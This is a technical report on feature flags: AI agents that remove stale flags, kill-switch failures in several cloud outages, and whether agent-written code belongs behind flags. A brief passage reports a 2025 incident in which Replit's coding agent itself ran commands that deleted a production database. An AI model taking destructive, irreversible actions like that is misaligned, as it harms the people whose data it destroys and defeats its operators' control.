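The fallback value in the shop's code is `false`, while the flag's live value is `true`. A tool that reads only the source code has no access to the live value. If it takes the fallback as the target value, it will keep `standardCheckout` and delete the new checkout. The next deployment will then send every customer to code that nobody has used for three months.

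Automated tests may not catch this mistake. The tool would also delete the new checkout's tests, since they cover code that no longer exists, and the old checkout's tests would still pass. A reviewer would have to notice that the tool had deleted the wrong checkout.

The live value settles some cases but not all:

| Fallback in the code | Live state | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `false` | On for 100% of users | Keep the new branch |
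| `false` | 0%, feature abandoned | Keep the old branch |
| `false` | 60%, rollout abandoned | Ask the team which branch it wants |
| `true` | 100%, used as a kill switch | Keep the flag |

A flag can also be in different states for different customers. Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, found that some of its flags were fully on for certain customers but still in use for others, for example because of compliance requirements. Its system therefore writes the desired final behavior into the task that an agent receives. Unleash similarly records whether a team kept or discarded a feature when someone marks its flag as complete. Recording the decision at that point is safer than inferring it months later from the flag's live value, which shows what customers are getting but not what the team intends.

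### Rule-based removal at Uber

Companies automated flag removal before they had AI agents. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes a tool that Uber built for its mobile apps. Piranha took a flag's name, the behavior to keep and the flag's owner as inputs. It converted the program into a syntax tree (a structured representation of the code), replaced each flag check with the value for the behavior being kept, and simplified the result by fixed rules. For instance, `if (true || x > 0)` becomes `if (true)`, and then the `if` disappears. Piranha generated removals for 1,381 stale flags, according to Chandratre and Datar's DoorDash study.

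Fixed rules work best when code checks a flag directly. DoorDash's code instead spreads each flag over three files. Adapted to the shop, the pattern looks like this:

```kotlin
// File 1: the flag's name
const val NEW_CHECKOUT = "new-checkout"

// File 2: a wrapper function
fun useNewCheckout(userId: String) =
    client.getBoolean(NEW_CHECKOUT, userId, false)

// File 3: the branch
if (flags.useNewCheckout(order.userId)) newCheckout(order)
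else standardCheckout(order)
```

A search for `new-checkout` finds only the first file. To reach the branch, a tool has to follow the constant to the wrapper function and the wrapper to every place that calls it. In the third file, a framework supplies the `flags` object at runtime, so the code there does not show which version of `useNewCheckout` will run.

Chandratre and Datar go too far in concluding that Piranha and its successor cannot work on such code, and they do not report trying either tool. Piranha could follow some wrapper functions. In the first example in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024), the successor deletes a wrapper in one file and updates a call to it in another. However, the successor identifies functions by name and number of arguments, so it can confuse two functions that match on both. Long chains of calls make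 such errors more likely. Piranha also did not handle flags whose values are numbers or text, which made up nine of the 50 flags in DoorDash's study.

Between April and November 2023, the successor proposed 4,701 flag removals at Uber. Engineers merged 1,431 of them, asked for further changes to 114 and rejected 182 because the flag was not stale. About one in ten of the removals they acted on was therefore for a flag that Uber still needed. Those errors came from the list of stale flags the tool received, not from its reading of the code.

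### Google's experiment flags

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses Google's Gemini model to remove flags left over from product experiments. It replaces a rule-based tool for C++ code that missed some cases. Google also wanted a tool that worked in any programming language.

Google's system uses both ordinary code search and Gemini to remove flags. The search finds the flag in the main program, where its name follows a standard pattern. It often fails in tests, because developers there use stand-in variables with similar but not identical names. Gemini therefore reads the program and its tests together and marks the matching test variables with comments. It then deletes the flag from both, using a target value it receives as input. Finally, the system checks that no references to the flag remain, the program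 builds and the tests pass.

Gemini did well on the main code and could delete functions that had become unreachable. The hardest part was tests that covered several flags or their interactions, and a human reviewer had to fix the ones that Gemini could not.

Nikolov and colleagues give no success rate for flag removal, so their paper is better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of whether removal is safe. They also had to slow down some of their AI-written code changes, which included other kinds of clean-up, because reviewers could not keep up. They suggest using a conventional program to compare the code's structure before and after a change and detect edits to functions that the model should not have touched, which would help with flag removal too.

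### DoorDash's 50 removals

In May 2026 DoorDash had over 56,000 flags in about 623 code repositories, and its engineers were creating about 2,300 more each month. The company counts a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, code still refers to it, and it is neither retired nor on a list of exceptions. By that definition, 1,659 flags were stale.

Chandratre and Datar built a system in which one agent plans the removals and others carry them out. The planning agent looks up each flag's live value and rollout percentage through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other services. It then proposes a target value and lists the affected files. An engineer confirms the value before any code changes.

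Up to four agents then work on each repository at once, each removing one flag. Each agent works in its own copy of the code, because in early trials agents edited the same files simultaneously and corrupted the results. An agent has an hour to finish. Before it proposes a change, the program must build and pass its tests, and the tests must run at least 95% of the changed lines.

The study covers the 50 most recent removals as of 14 April 2026:

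| Complexity | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after revision | Failed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 min | $2.69 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 min | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 min | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 min | $4.79 |

In the five failures, the agent deleted most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls, and an engineer had to finish the work.

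At the average cost and time per flag, agents would remove all 1,659 stale flags for about $7,900 in about 380 hours of agent time. DoorDash estimates that engineers would need between 1,659 and 3,318 hours to do it by hand. The agents' figures leave out the time people spend confirming target values and reviewing changes, which the study did not measure. At 15 minutes a flag, that work would add about 415 hours and cost DoorDash far more than the agents.

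Results from other companies are similar but less detailed. Atlassian merged more than 500 removals by agents in 70 days, and reported that 29 of 31 removals in an earlier batch needed no manual code changes. It sells the agent it used and does not say how many removals caused faults. Hagoel (2026), in *How We Used AI to Clean Up 200+ Feature Flags*, describes a free tool built at the software company Relevance AI, with much the same design as DoorDash's, but gives no success rate.

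### Whether the agents broke anything

Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs or regressions (faults in something that used to work) from any of the 50 removals. They conclude that an agent's removals may be incomplete, leaving dead code behind, but do not break working code.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion fully. If each removal has a chance *p* of causing a regression, the chance of seeing none in 50 is

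(1 − *p*)^50

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, removing all 1,659 stale flags would cause about 97 regressions. DoorDash would need about 300 removals without a regression to show that the rate is below 1%.

The 6% limit holds only if the sample represents the company's other flags and someone would have noticed any regression. The 50 flags were not a random sample, and all came from Kotlin programs. If engineers started with flags they knew well, later removals may go worse. The paper gives no follow-up period, and a fault in a month-end invoice could take weeks to appear.

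The paper also gives two inconsistent explanations for the 14 revisions. Both attribute six to insufficient test coverage. The first attributes the other eight to leftover dead code. The second, which breaks the revisions down by complexity, attributes six of those eight to incorrect changes to tests and only two to unused variables. DoorDash's blog post on the system, *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (2026), repeats only the first explanation.

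An incorrect test is more serious than a harmless unused variable because it can hide a fault. Six removals initially failed DoorDash's automated checks, all because of insufficient test coverage. If the second account is right, the incorrect tests must have passed those checks before people found them during review. Atlassian had a related problem in a trial of nine removals, where the only failure was missing logic that no test covered.

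Chandratre and Datar plan to let the system skip the engineer's confirmation for low-risk flags, such as an on/off flag at 100% whose fallback matches its live value. Requiring this match rules out the error that would delete the shop's new checkout. However, a kill switch set up as Datadog recommends, normally on with a fallback of `true`, also fits this description. If nobody has needed it for 90 days, only the list of exceptions protects it from removal. A typical release flag, with a fallback of `false`, would not qualify for automatic approval. The rule would be safer if it also required a record that the flag was created for a temporary release.

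Better models will probably miss fewer links in long chains of calls. They still can't learn from the source code alone that a rollout stopped at 60% or that the operations team relies on a flag.

### What happens when the flag's record disappears

After the flag and the old checkout code are removed, going back to the old checkout takes a new build and deployment instead of a flag change. But nobody can turn it back on by accident. Barik and colleagues warn that if dead code is left in place, an error in the flag service can make it run again.

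Deleting the flag's record too early also makes programs use the fallback, and unlike an outage of the flag service, the problem doesn't end on its own. Suppose the shop has 40 servers, and someone deletes the record when only 30 have the cleaned-up code. The other ten still evaluate `new-checkout`, but the flag service no longer has that flag, so they use `false`. If traffic is evenly spread, a quarter of customers get the old checkout. Engineers may struggle to find the cause, because nobody flipped the flag and it no longer appears in the service's list.

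A rollback can cause the problem even after a complete deployment. If the shop returns to last week's version because of an unrelated bug, that version checks the flag again. Customers keep the new checkout if the flag's record still exists and the flag is on, but they all go back to the old one if the record is gone.

Programs outside the shop's servers, such as old versions of its mobile app, may also depend on the record. A flag may appear in several repositories, and removing it from one leaves the others unchanged. Sonar advises developers to delete the flag from the database only after releasing the cleaned-up code and, for mobile apps, only after all users have updated.

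### A safe order and two waiting periods

FeatBit's *Stale Flag Cleanup Automation* recommends changing the code first, then deploying it, verifying the result and archiving the flag. The problems above suggest a few more steps:

1. Confirm the target value with the flag's owner and check that the flag is not a kill switch.
2. Leave the flag at its target value for everyone and block further changes to it.
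3. Let any queued jobs that started on the old path finish.
4. Deploy the removal separately from other changes, so that reversing it undoes nothing else.
5. Check which version each server is running.
6. Wait until no program evaluates the flag and the team no longer expects to roll back to a version that does.
7. Archive the record, and keep the name blocked so that nobody can reuse it.

The team needs to wait twice, once before removing the code and again before archiving the record. The first wait should be long enough to show that the new behavior works. If *n* orders go through without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To be confident that fewer than one in 10,000 orders fail, a shop therefore needs 30,000 orders without a failure, which takes 30 days at full rollout if it gets 1,000 orders a day. It should wait longer if part of the feature runs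 rarely, such as a quarterly tax report.

Hagoel's tool can be set to wait 30 days, Uber used periods such as eight weeks, and DoorDash waits 90 days. DoorDash and Uber count from the last change to the flag, so a flag can pass the waiting period even if its feature never reached all users.

The second wait starts when the last server has the cleaned-up code:

second wait = the longest of (longest running job, rollback period, life of old app versions)

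If the shop's longest job takes six hours and the team might return to any version from the past 14 days, the shop should keep the flag's record for at least 14 days. If the mobile app also checks the flag and some customers take a year to update, the shop should keep the record for a year, unless it blocks old versions sooner. Keeping the record doesn't delay the main benefit, because the old code is already gone from the servers and a record that nobody changes needs very little upkeep.

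A flag service that counts evaluations can show whether any program still uses a flag, provided that every program reports its evaluations to the service. A week without evaluations is not enough to show that the flag is unused if a program that uses it runs once a month.

For mobile apps, the shop can prepare by changing the fallback to `true` once the new checkout is fully rolled out and has proved reliable. Customers who install that version will keep the new checkout even if someone deletes the record too early.

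## When does a kill switch fail or cause an outage itself?

A kill switch fails when the rest of the program can't run properly without the feature, or when operators can't reach the switch. It causes an outage when someone turns off the wrong thing or too much at once. All of this happened in 2025 at Cloudflare, Google and LaunchDarkly. Where the companies published detailed timelines, staff spent far longer finding the cause or getting access to the controls than waiting for the controls to take effect.

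### An untested off state: Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for many websites. On 5 December 2025, it caused an outage by switching off an internal test tool that did not itself affect customers' traffic. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web requests on its network.

Cloudflare engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it checks for attacks, and the engineers were raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. According to Cloudflare (2025), they released this change gradually and noticed during the release that a tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool just then, so they turned it off with a kill switch, through a system that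 updates every server within seconds.

Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects requests, and an action such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules, and the test tool depended on a rule of this type. Staff had used the kill switch successfully in earlier incidents and followed the written procedure this time too, but nobody had ever used it on an "execute" rule. In simplified form, the code did this:

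```lua
-- Step 1: run the rule, unless it is switched off
if rule.action == "execute" and not switched_off(rule) then
  result.execute = run_ruleset(rule.target)
end

-- Step 2: collect the results
if rule.action == "execute" then
  result.execute.results = find_results(rule)   -- error
end
```

Step 1 correctly skipped the rule, so `result.execute` didn't exist. Step 2 checked only the type of rule and tried to store results in `result.execute`. The program stopped with an error, and the visitor got an error page. Adding `and result.execute` to the second condition would have prevented this. The fault had been in the code for years, but it affected only customers who used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules and were still on its older proxy, the program that handles each request. The newer proxy did not fail. It is written in Rust, a language that makes this kind of mistake much harder.

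The change went out at 08:47 UTC, reached the whole network by 08:48, and triggered automatic alerts at 08:50. Engineers reversed it at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The switch took about a minute to apply the change and another to reverse it, but 21 of the 25 minutes from the change to recovery passed between the alerts and the reversal. Cloudflare says it identified the problem soon after the change. Its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), adds that security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. Getting access may have taken longer than finding the cause, although Cloudflare gives no breakdown.

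The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favors kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. Kill switches are especially prone to this because the code for the off state rarely runs.

The shop could make the same mistake with its support agent. When the refund tool is off, `runTool` returns an error message instead of a refund. If the next line of the program reads `result.refund.amount`, switching off refunds will crash the whole conversation.

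### A flag turned off by mistake: Google, 19 May 2025

Google Compute Engine rents out virtual machines, simulated computers running on Google's hardware. The incident report, Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), says the flag disabled by mistake controlled how the service reports each machine's state to its other components. Google normally makes such changes gradually, but the checks that should have enforced this didn't trigger, and the change spread rapidly.

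Spot machines, which Google rents at a discount because it can take them back at any time, then got stuck while shutting down. The backlog slowed operations on all types of machine in some regions. Machines already running kept working, but in Iowa and Northern Virginia a typical request to create, change or delete one took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours.

| Phase | Pacific time | Duration |
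|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault to first alert | 20:23 to 21:08 | 45 min |
| Alert to start of rollback | 21:08 to 03:29 | 6 h 21 min |
| Rollback | 03:29 to 03:55 | 26 min |
| Recovery | 03:55 to 05:05 | 1 h 10 min |

The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. The wait before the rollback took 73% of that time, and the rollback itself took 5%, so the incident would still have lasted more than eight hours if Google had been able to restore the flag instantly.

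Google says only that engineers began the rollback once they understood the nature and scope of the problem. One likely reason for the delay is that customers saw slow requests for new machines, while the fault was in how the system reported the state of old ones. Engineers also had no reason to suspect the flag, because nobody had meant to turn it off. A list of every flag whose value changed shortly before the first symptoms would help in such a case. The list has to come from the live values, because a record of intended changes would leave out the mistake.

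A gradual rollout might not have caught the fault unless each stage lasted long enough for the backlog to trigger an alert. That took 45 minutes even with the change spreading rapidly. If Google had moved to a new region every ten minutes, and one region's backlog had taken as long to trigger the alert, the change would have reached five regions by then.

### Turning off too much: Cloudflare's storage service, 6 February 2025

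Cloudflare had an earlier outage in which an off switch worked as designed but was far too broad. An employee responding to a report of a phishing site stored on R2, the company's file storage service, turned off the R2 Gateway instead of blocking that site. All customers read and write their files through this program, and Cloudflare reports that every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes.

Engineers found the cause 28 minutes into the outage. They tried to turn the gateway back on, but the tool that had turned it off had no direct way to undo the action, and their admin tool relied on R2 and was down as well. An operations team with deeper access had to step in, and the gateway needed a redeployment before it would work. Service returned 31 minutes after engineers found the cause.

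A much narrower switch helped during the same outage. Jobs trying to send customers' logs to R2 had used up the capacity that other log deliveries needed. Operators turned off only those jobs, and the other deliveries recovered.

Cloudflare has since blocked this kind of shutdown for its own internal accounts. It also planned to require a second person's approval before an employee goes beyond the remedies the system recommends. A second approval takes time, so it is better suited to actions that affect every customer than to those that block a single site.

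### Switches nobody could reach: LaunchDarkly, 20 October 2025

LaunchDarkly's flag service depended heavily on one group of Amazon data centers in Virginia, which had a major outage beginning late on 19 October. The disruption at LaunchDarkly had two phases, and by the company's own account a different part of the service failed in each:

| Pacific time | Could US customers change a flag? | Did programs receive changes? |
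|---|---|---|
| 11:50 p.m. to 11:40 a.m. | Less and less, as the website and API (the interface for other programs) failed | Servers could connect, though updates were sometimes late. US browsers and mobile apps using streaming got none |
| 11:48 a.m. to 12:05 a.m. | Yes | Up to about 99% of server connections failed worldwide, and US streaming was the last to recover |

LaunchDarkly caused the second phase itself. To reduce the load on its website, it sent flag traffic along an older route whose caches were empty. Customers' programs kept retrying their connections and overwhelmed the streaming service.

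LaunchDarkly later said its website was back to normal by 11:40 a.m. But according to the status updates it published at the time, copied in Pingoru's *LaunchDarkly incident* (2025), the website was taking only 10 to 20% of its traffic at 1:55 p.m. and had fully recovered an hour later. So for part of the afternoon, some customers probably could neither change a flag nor get the change to their servers.

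Programs that were already running usually kept their last known flag values, but customers who needed to switch something off had few options. At 12:47 p.m. LaunchDarkly advised customers not to change their software's connection settings. At 4:42 p.m., almost five hours into the second phase, it recommended switching servers from streaming to polling. Customers would usually have to redeploy or restart their programs to do this, causing the delay that flags are supposed to avoid.

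The effect was worse on FireHydrant, which sells software for managing incidents, including tools for calling engineers to an emergency. FireHydrant's *Service Status Update* (2025) explains that a cache expired, LaunchDarkly became unreachable, and flags took the value `false`. This turned off features customers already relied on. Customers could not call engineers manually for 74 minutes, and one large customer had login failures for 86 minutes. Automatic alerts kept working. FireHydrant counts both periods from 19:08 UTC, although its timeline also gives 19:20 as the start.

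FireHydrant's engineers fixed the problem by writing the flag values directly into the code and deploying it. They restored manual calls by 20:22 and finished deploying all the patches at 23:07. The company has promised to review the fallback value of every production flag.

A customer's kill switches can also stay broken after the flag service recovers. After another outage on 10 July 2026, some customers' servers had stopped trying to connect. LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026) warned that these servers might not receive any flag changes until someone restarted them. Customers could spot the problem from messages in their own logs, such as "giving up permanently". LaunchDarkly's follow-up advice (2026) was to create a second access key if servers still couldn't connect after a restart.

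For 12 minutes on 26 August 2026, a configuration change at LaunchDarkly caused errors for servers opening new streaming connections. LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) says existing connections were not affected. Restarting servers during such an outage could make matters worse, because a restarted server has to open a new connection.

### Instant or gradual?

The speed that operators want from a kill switch also carried Cloudflare's December error to its whole network before anyone could see it.

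Another fast change had caused an outage 17 days earlier. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a bug in the program that generated a data file for detecting bots. Cloudflare's plans after the outage included "more global kill switches for features" (quoted in sysdesign-wiki, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). Such a switch would let staff turn off bot detection immediately and repair the file later.

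In both outages, Cloudflare sent a change to its whole network without trying it on a small part first. That is better evidence of a problem than the short time between the outages, which doesn't prove that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable. Surfing Complexity points out that clusters are normal in random events. If 12 plane crashes a year happen at random, the chance of exactly one in each month is only about 0.005%.

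*Code Orange* concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In 2026 Cloudflare introduced Snapstone, an internal system that releases configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if monitoring finds a problem. Teams can use it for control flags like the one involved in December. Cloudflare says Snapstone and related work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for December, since the faulty code failed on the first affected request, but it is the company's own judgment, and neither outage has recurred to test it.

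Stages make a kill switch slower. Suppose the shop turns off a faulty feature on 1% of its servers for two minutes, then on 10% for two minutes, then on 50% for two minutes, and finally everywhere. The fault continues on the remaining servers, which adds up to the equivalent of

(0.99 × 2) + (0.90 × 2) + (0.50 × 2) = 4.8 minutes at full scale

An instant flip avoids those 4.8 minutes but may cause an outage of its own. Let *f* be the share of requests that the fault is already breaking, and *q* the chance that the flip goes wrong. If a bad flip would do as much damage as Cloudflare's, it would break 28% of requests for 25 minutes, or 7 minutes at full scale. If the first stage would catch a bad flip almost at once, the instant flip is better when

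4.8 × *f* > 7 × *q*

An instant flip is worthwhile even with a 68% chance of going wrong if every request is failing, but if only 1% are failing, that chance has to be below 0.7%. Cloudflare's test tool wasn't breaking any customer requests, so flipping instantly had no benefit that could justify any risk.

This calculation counts only failed requests. An agent that is paying false refunds may cause no failed requests while it loses money every second, so the shop should stop it at once. An instant flip is also reasonable for reversing a change that has just gone wrong, because the earlier state was working minutes ago. In December the fast system that spread the error also ended it within a minute. Cloudflare says only that "most" changes now go out progressively, so some are still instant, but it doesn't list which ones.

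Even in an emergency, there is usually time for a brief trial. During an outage in July 2025, Cloudflare tried its fix in one test location before deploying it faster than its normal schedule allowed, according to sysdesign-wiki's *progressive configuration rollout*. A two-minute trial on a few servers running the older proxy with the standard rules would have exposed the December error.

People tend to use emergency routes for ordinary work. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) observes that the fastest ways to change a system are often open to more people than code changes are, and get less review. A team can limit this by reserving the instant route for declared incidents and sending every other change, including disabling unused tools, through the rollout stages.

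### What health checks miss

Google's Firebase, a set of services for mobile apps, had an outage on 28 September 2026 that began when engineers deleted a stale flag from the configuration that apps download but left a reference to it. Mourits and Kahn (2026), in *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026*, explain that the missing flag made apps on iPhones and other Apple devices crash. Firebase released configuration changes globally because it sometimes uses these flags as kill switches, so the two-line clean-up was also released globally.

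Firebase served the bad configuration for 2 hours and 11 minutes. Developers' crash alerts spiked after 18 minutes, finding the cause took another 77, and the rollback took 36. Google's status dashboards stayed green throughout because they relied mainly on the health of its own servers, and the crashes happened on customers' phones. Mourits and Kahn promise a more gradual rollout, which will help only if Google uses measurements that detect such crashes. A staged rollout that used the same measurements as the dashboards would have continued to 100%.

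An automatic response to a failure can make it worse. During a 20-hour Microsoft outage in November 2026, automated systems moved traffic away from servers that had stopped responding and overloaded the ones that still worked. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix*). A program that flips kill switches automatically needs a limit on how much it may turn off before a person takes over.

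Firebase plans to have its software ignore any corrupt flag and use saved values, and Cloudflare's systems keep the last working configuration when a new one is unreadable. But if the unreadable update was meant to turn a feature off, the feature keeps running. Each server should therefore report which version of the settings it is using, so that operators can tell when a kill switch has not taken effect.

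### Testing the off state

Like an old checkout that nobody uses any more, a kill switch can break without anyone noticing, so it needs regular tests. If the team repairs every fault that a test finds, the chance that a switch is broken at the moment someone needs it is roughly

months between tests / (2 × average months until a change breaks it)

Suppose a change breaks the kill switch once every five years on average. If the team tests the switch once a year, the chance that it is broken when someone needs it is about 10% (12 months / (2 × 60 months)). Monthly tests reduce that chance to below 1%.

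Cloudflare's kill switch worked on other kinds of rule, but the fault with "execute" rules had been there for years, and even frequent tests would not have caught it if they covered only familiar cases. A team should list every kind of thing a switch can disable and try each one at least once. The tests should also include every version of the program still in use, since testing only Cloudflare's new proxy would have missed the fault in its old one. paddo describes a similar gap at Microsoft's Azure Front Door, where a customer's valid settings caused an outage in October 2025 after passing through two versions of the control system. Microsoft had no test that covered both versions together.

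The shop could test its recommendations switch by turning the panel off for 1% of customers for ten minutes on a quiet weekday morning. Besides confirming that the flag changes to `false`, engineers should check that pages still load, that orders still go through and that the panel returns when they turn it back on. Testing on a small group limits the harm if the switch is faulty.

Each switch should disable as little as possible. If the shop has a switch for each of its agent's tools and another for the whole agent, only the whole-agent switch should need a second approval. Before anyone confirms a change, the screen should show which features and how many customers it will affect. A warning that the action would disable storage for every customer might well have prevented the R2 mistake.

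Tests don't help if nobody built a switch. paddo notes that adding one during an outage requires the deployment the team wants to avoid. In Microsoft's case, the faulty code had been running since July, and Stokel-Walker quotes a security engineer who found it striking that there was "nothing to roll back". A flag could have helped only if Microsoft had kept both the flag and a working old code path for four months. GitLab's two-month limit on flags that reduce deployment risk would have required removing it by then. Code that everything else depends on may therefore justify a permanent switch, despite the upkeep.

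### A separate way in

Operators should be able to reach a kill switch without relying on any system they might use it to fix. Cloudflare's engineers could not restore R2 with a tool that relied on R2. Many Cloudflare customers had a similar problem in November 2025, when Turnstile, Cloudflare's product for checking whether a visitor is human, was down. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in and had no API token could not change their settings.

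Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important internal services. Before these changes, only a handful of people had emergency access, which Cloudflare calls "break glass", and they had a limited set of tools. Each extra access route is one more that an attacker could use. Short-lived permissions, an alert whenever someone uses them and a review afterward would reduce that risk.

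The shop can protect itself against an outage at its flag service with a local override, a setting that each server checks first:

```js
const override = readLocalOverride("new-checkout");
const useNew = override ?? await flags.getBooleanValue(
  "new-checkout", false, { userId: user.id }
);
```

If the override file contains a value, the program uses it and doesn't contact the flag service. Otherwise it evaluates the flag as usual. Engineers need a way to copy the file to every server without relying on the flag service or, preferably, its login system. The override should expire after a few hours, because a forgotten override would make the servers ignore the flag even though it appears to work in the flag service.

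### Rehearsing the whole repair

On 7 April 2026, after exercises in small teams, Cloudflare held a drill of its emergency procedures with more than 200 people. It hasn't published how long they took to get access or which steps failed, so the drill shows that Cloudflare is practising but is weak evidence that it is ready. LaunchDarkly was testing its disaster recovery every quarter before its October outage and has since promised to make the tests more realistic.

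Drills most need to be realistic when they test bringing services back. Stokel-Walker reports that companies rarely test restarting servers while traffic is waiting for them. The second phase of LaunchDarkly's outage began when reconnecting programs overwhelmed its streaming service, and a smaller surge followed the R2 outage. A drill on an idle test system would not reproduce either problem, so at least some drills need simulated traffic close to real volume.

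A small company could run this drill in an hour. An engineer who did not build the kill switch gets a description of the symptoms and, with the flag service's website blocked, has to find the cause, turn off the right feature and restore it under load. A colleague records how long each step took and which passwords or permissions were missing.

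## Should all code written by agents be put behind flags?

Teams probably should not put all agent-written code behind flags. A flag is worth adding when an agent's change could do serious harm and the team can keep the old behavior alongside the new. For most other changes, a team does better to deploy gradually and roll back automatically if errors rise. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI-assisted teams ship more faulty changes, but no one appears to have measured whether flags reduce the harm.

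### The case for flagging everything

Agents produce changes faster than people can review them. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes the increase at one company, and teams in a JetBrains report describe pressure on reviews (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*). *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) had no recorded human review.

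*Without feature flags, your AI software will break you* (Østhus, 2026) argues that all non-trivial code needs a flag. The argument applies even if agents write code as well as people do, because more changes of the same quality still mean more failures. If each change has its own flag, a team can show it to a few users first and reverse it separately. *How can feature flags act as kill switches* (Casalboni, 2026) says that rolling back without flags takes 4 to 40 minutes and may also remove changes that were fine, eleven of them in its example. GrowthBook's *Feature flags in AI-led development* recommends putting every change an agent writes behind a flag by default.

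All three sources have a commercial interest in feature flags, since Østhus runs Unleash, Casalboni works there, and GrowthBook is a competitor. Even so, Unleash's tool adds a flag only to changes it rates as risky, and Casalboni warns that flagging every generated function would leave "thousands of toggles and no way to reason about them".

### The case against

Every flag adds a branch to test and a removal task. Suppose a shop is short of review time, its agents merge 200 changes a month, and each change has its own flag that stays for three months. The shop would have about 600 flags at a time, and its engineers would have to review 200 removals a month on top of the changes themselves. At 15 minutes each, the removals would add 50 hours of review a month. Taken literally, the rule would also require an endless series of flags, because an agent that removes a flag has written another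 change that needs one.

Agents may also put flags in the wrong places. An agent told to flag everything may flag a spelling correction but fail to flag a change to a function that both the old and new checkouts use.

An easy off switch can become an excuse for weak review. GrowthBook would rather have reviewers approve the rollout plan than read individual lines of code. A rollout plan limits how many customers a fault affects, but someone still has to notice the fault, and a missing permission check produces no errors. A 5% rollout also does little to stop an attacker, who can register new accounts until one lands in the 5%. With 20 accounts, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

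GrowthBook also cites a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives, and blames the lack of a kill switch. A flag around code the agent wrote would not have helped, because the agent ran the damaging commands itself. A kill switch for the agent would have helped only if someone had used it before the deletion.

### Whether AI-written code fails more often

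Google Cloud's DORA research program surveys people who work in software. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* found that respondents who used and trusted AI more also reported more instability, meaning roughly that more of their changes failed in production and needed repair. This correlation across respondents does not prove that AI caused the instability. It is also weak evidence about agents, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode.

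Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They followed merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects and looked for later changes that fixed them. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. People may also have given agents different kinds of task, and a fix doesn't necessarily mean there was an outage.

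At the same rates, if people made 1,000 changes a month, roughly 23 would need a fix. If agents made 2,000, roughly 74 would. At the human rate, about 47 of those 2,000 would need a fix, so the extra volume and the higher failure rate each account for about half of the increase. But more than 96% of the agents' changes had no verified fix within the month, so if every one had been put behind a flag, most of the flags would have been on code that worked.

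Figures from build systems are harder to interpret. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), published by a company that runs automated builds and tests, found that AI-driven changes were breaking more often and taking longer to fix. By October, success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low, according to Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026). Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, objects that CircleCI's main measure counts runs of the build and test process, not production deployments. If a test catches a fault before deployment, a flag would add nothing.

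Rejected pull requests are a poor measure too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 of them and found observable failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Some of the others were duplicates or had gone inactive.

### Whether flags reduce the harm

None of those studies compares flagged changes with unflagged ones. The closest evidence is DORA's research on rollback in version control, which stores a team's code history. DORA found that AI use was associated with a larger gain in team performance where people rolled back more often, but says that relying on rollback "does not directly reduce instability".

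Flags probably wouldn't reduce the change failure rate either, at least as DORA measures it. The survey counts a change as failed if it degrades service and needs a remedy, so a fault that someone fixes by quickly turning off a flag would presumably still count. The benefit should appear in recovery time instead, which has plenty of room for improvement, since only 21.3% of respondents said they generally restore service in less than an hour.

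A sample calculation in DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) shows how much recovery time could matter:

downtime cost = deployments × failure rate × hours to recover × cost per hour

before AI: 50 × 5% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000 a year

after AI: 56 × 6% × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000 a year

Cutting recovery from four hours to just under three would cancel the increase. All of these inputs are assumptions, including the rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%. A flag could save that hour if redeploying causes the delay, but most of the delay in the Google and Cloudflare outages described earlier had other causes.

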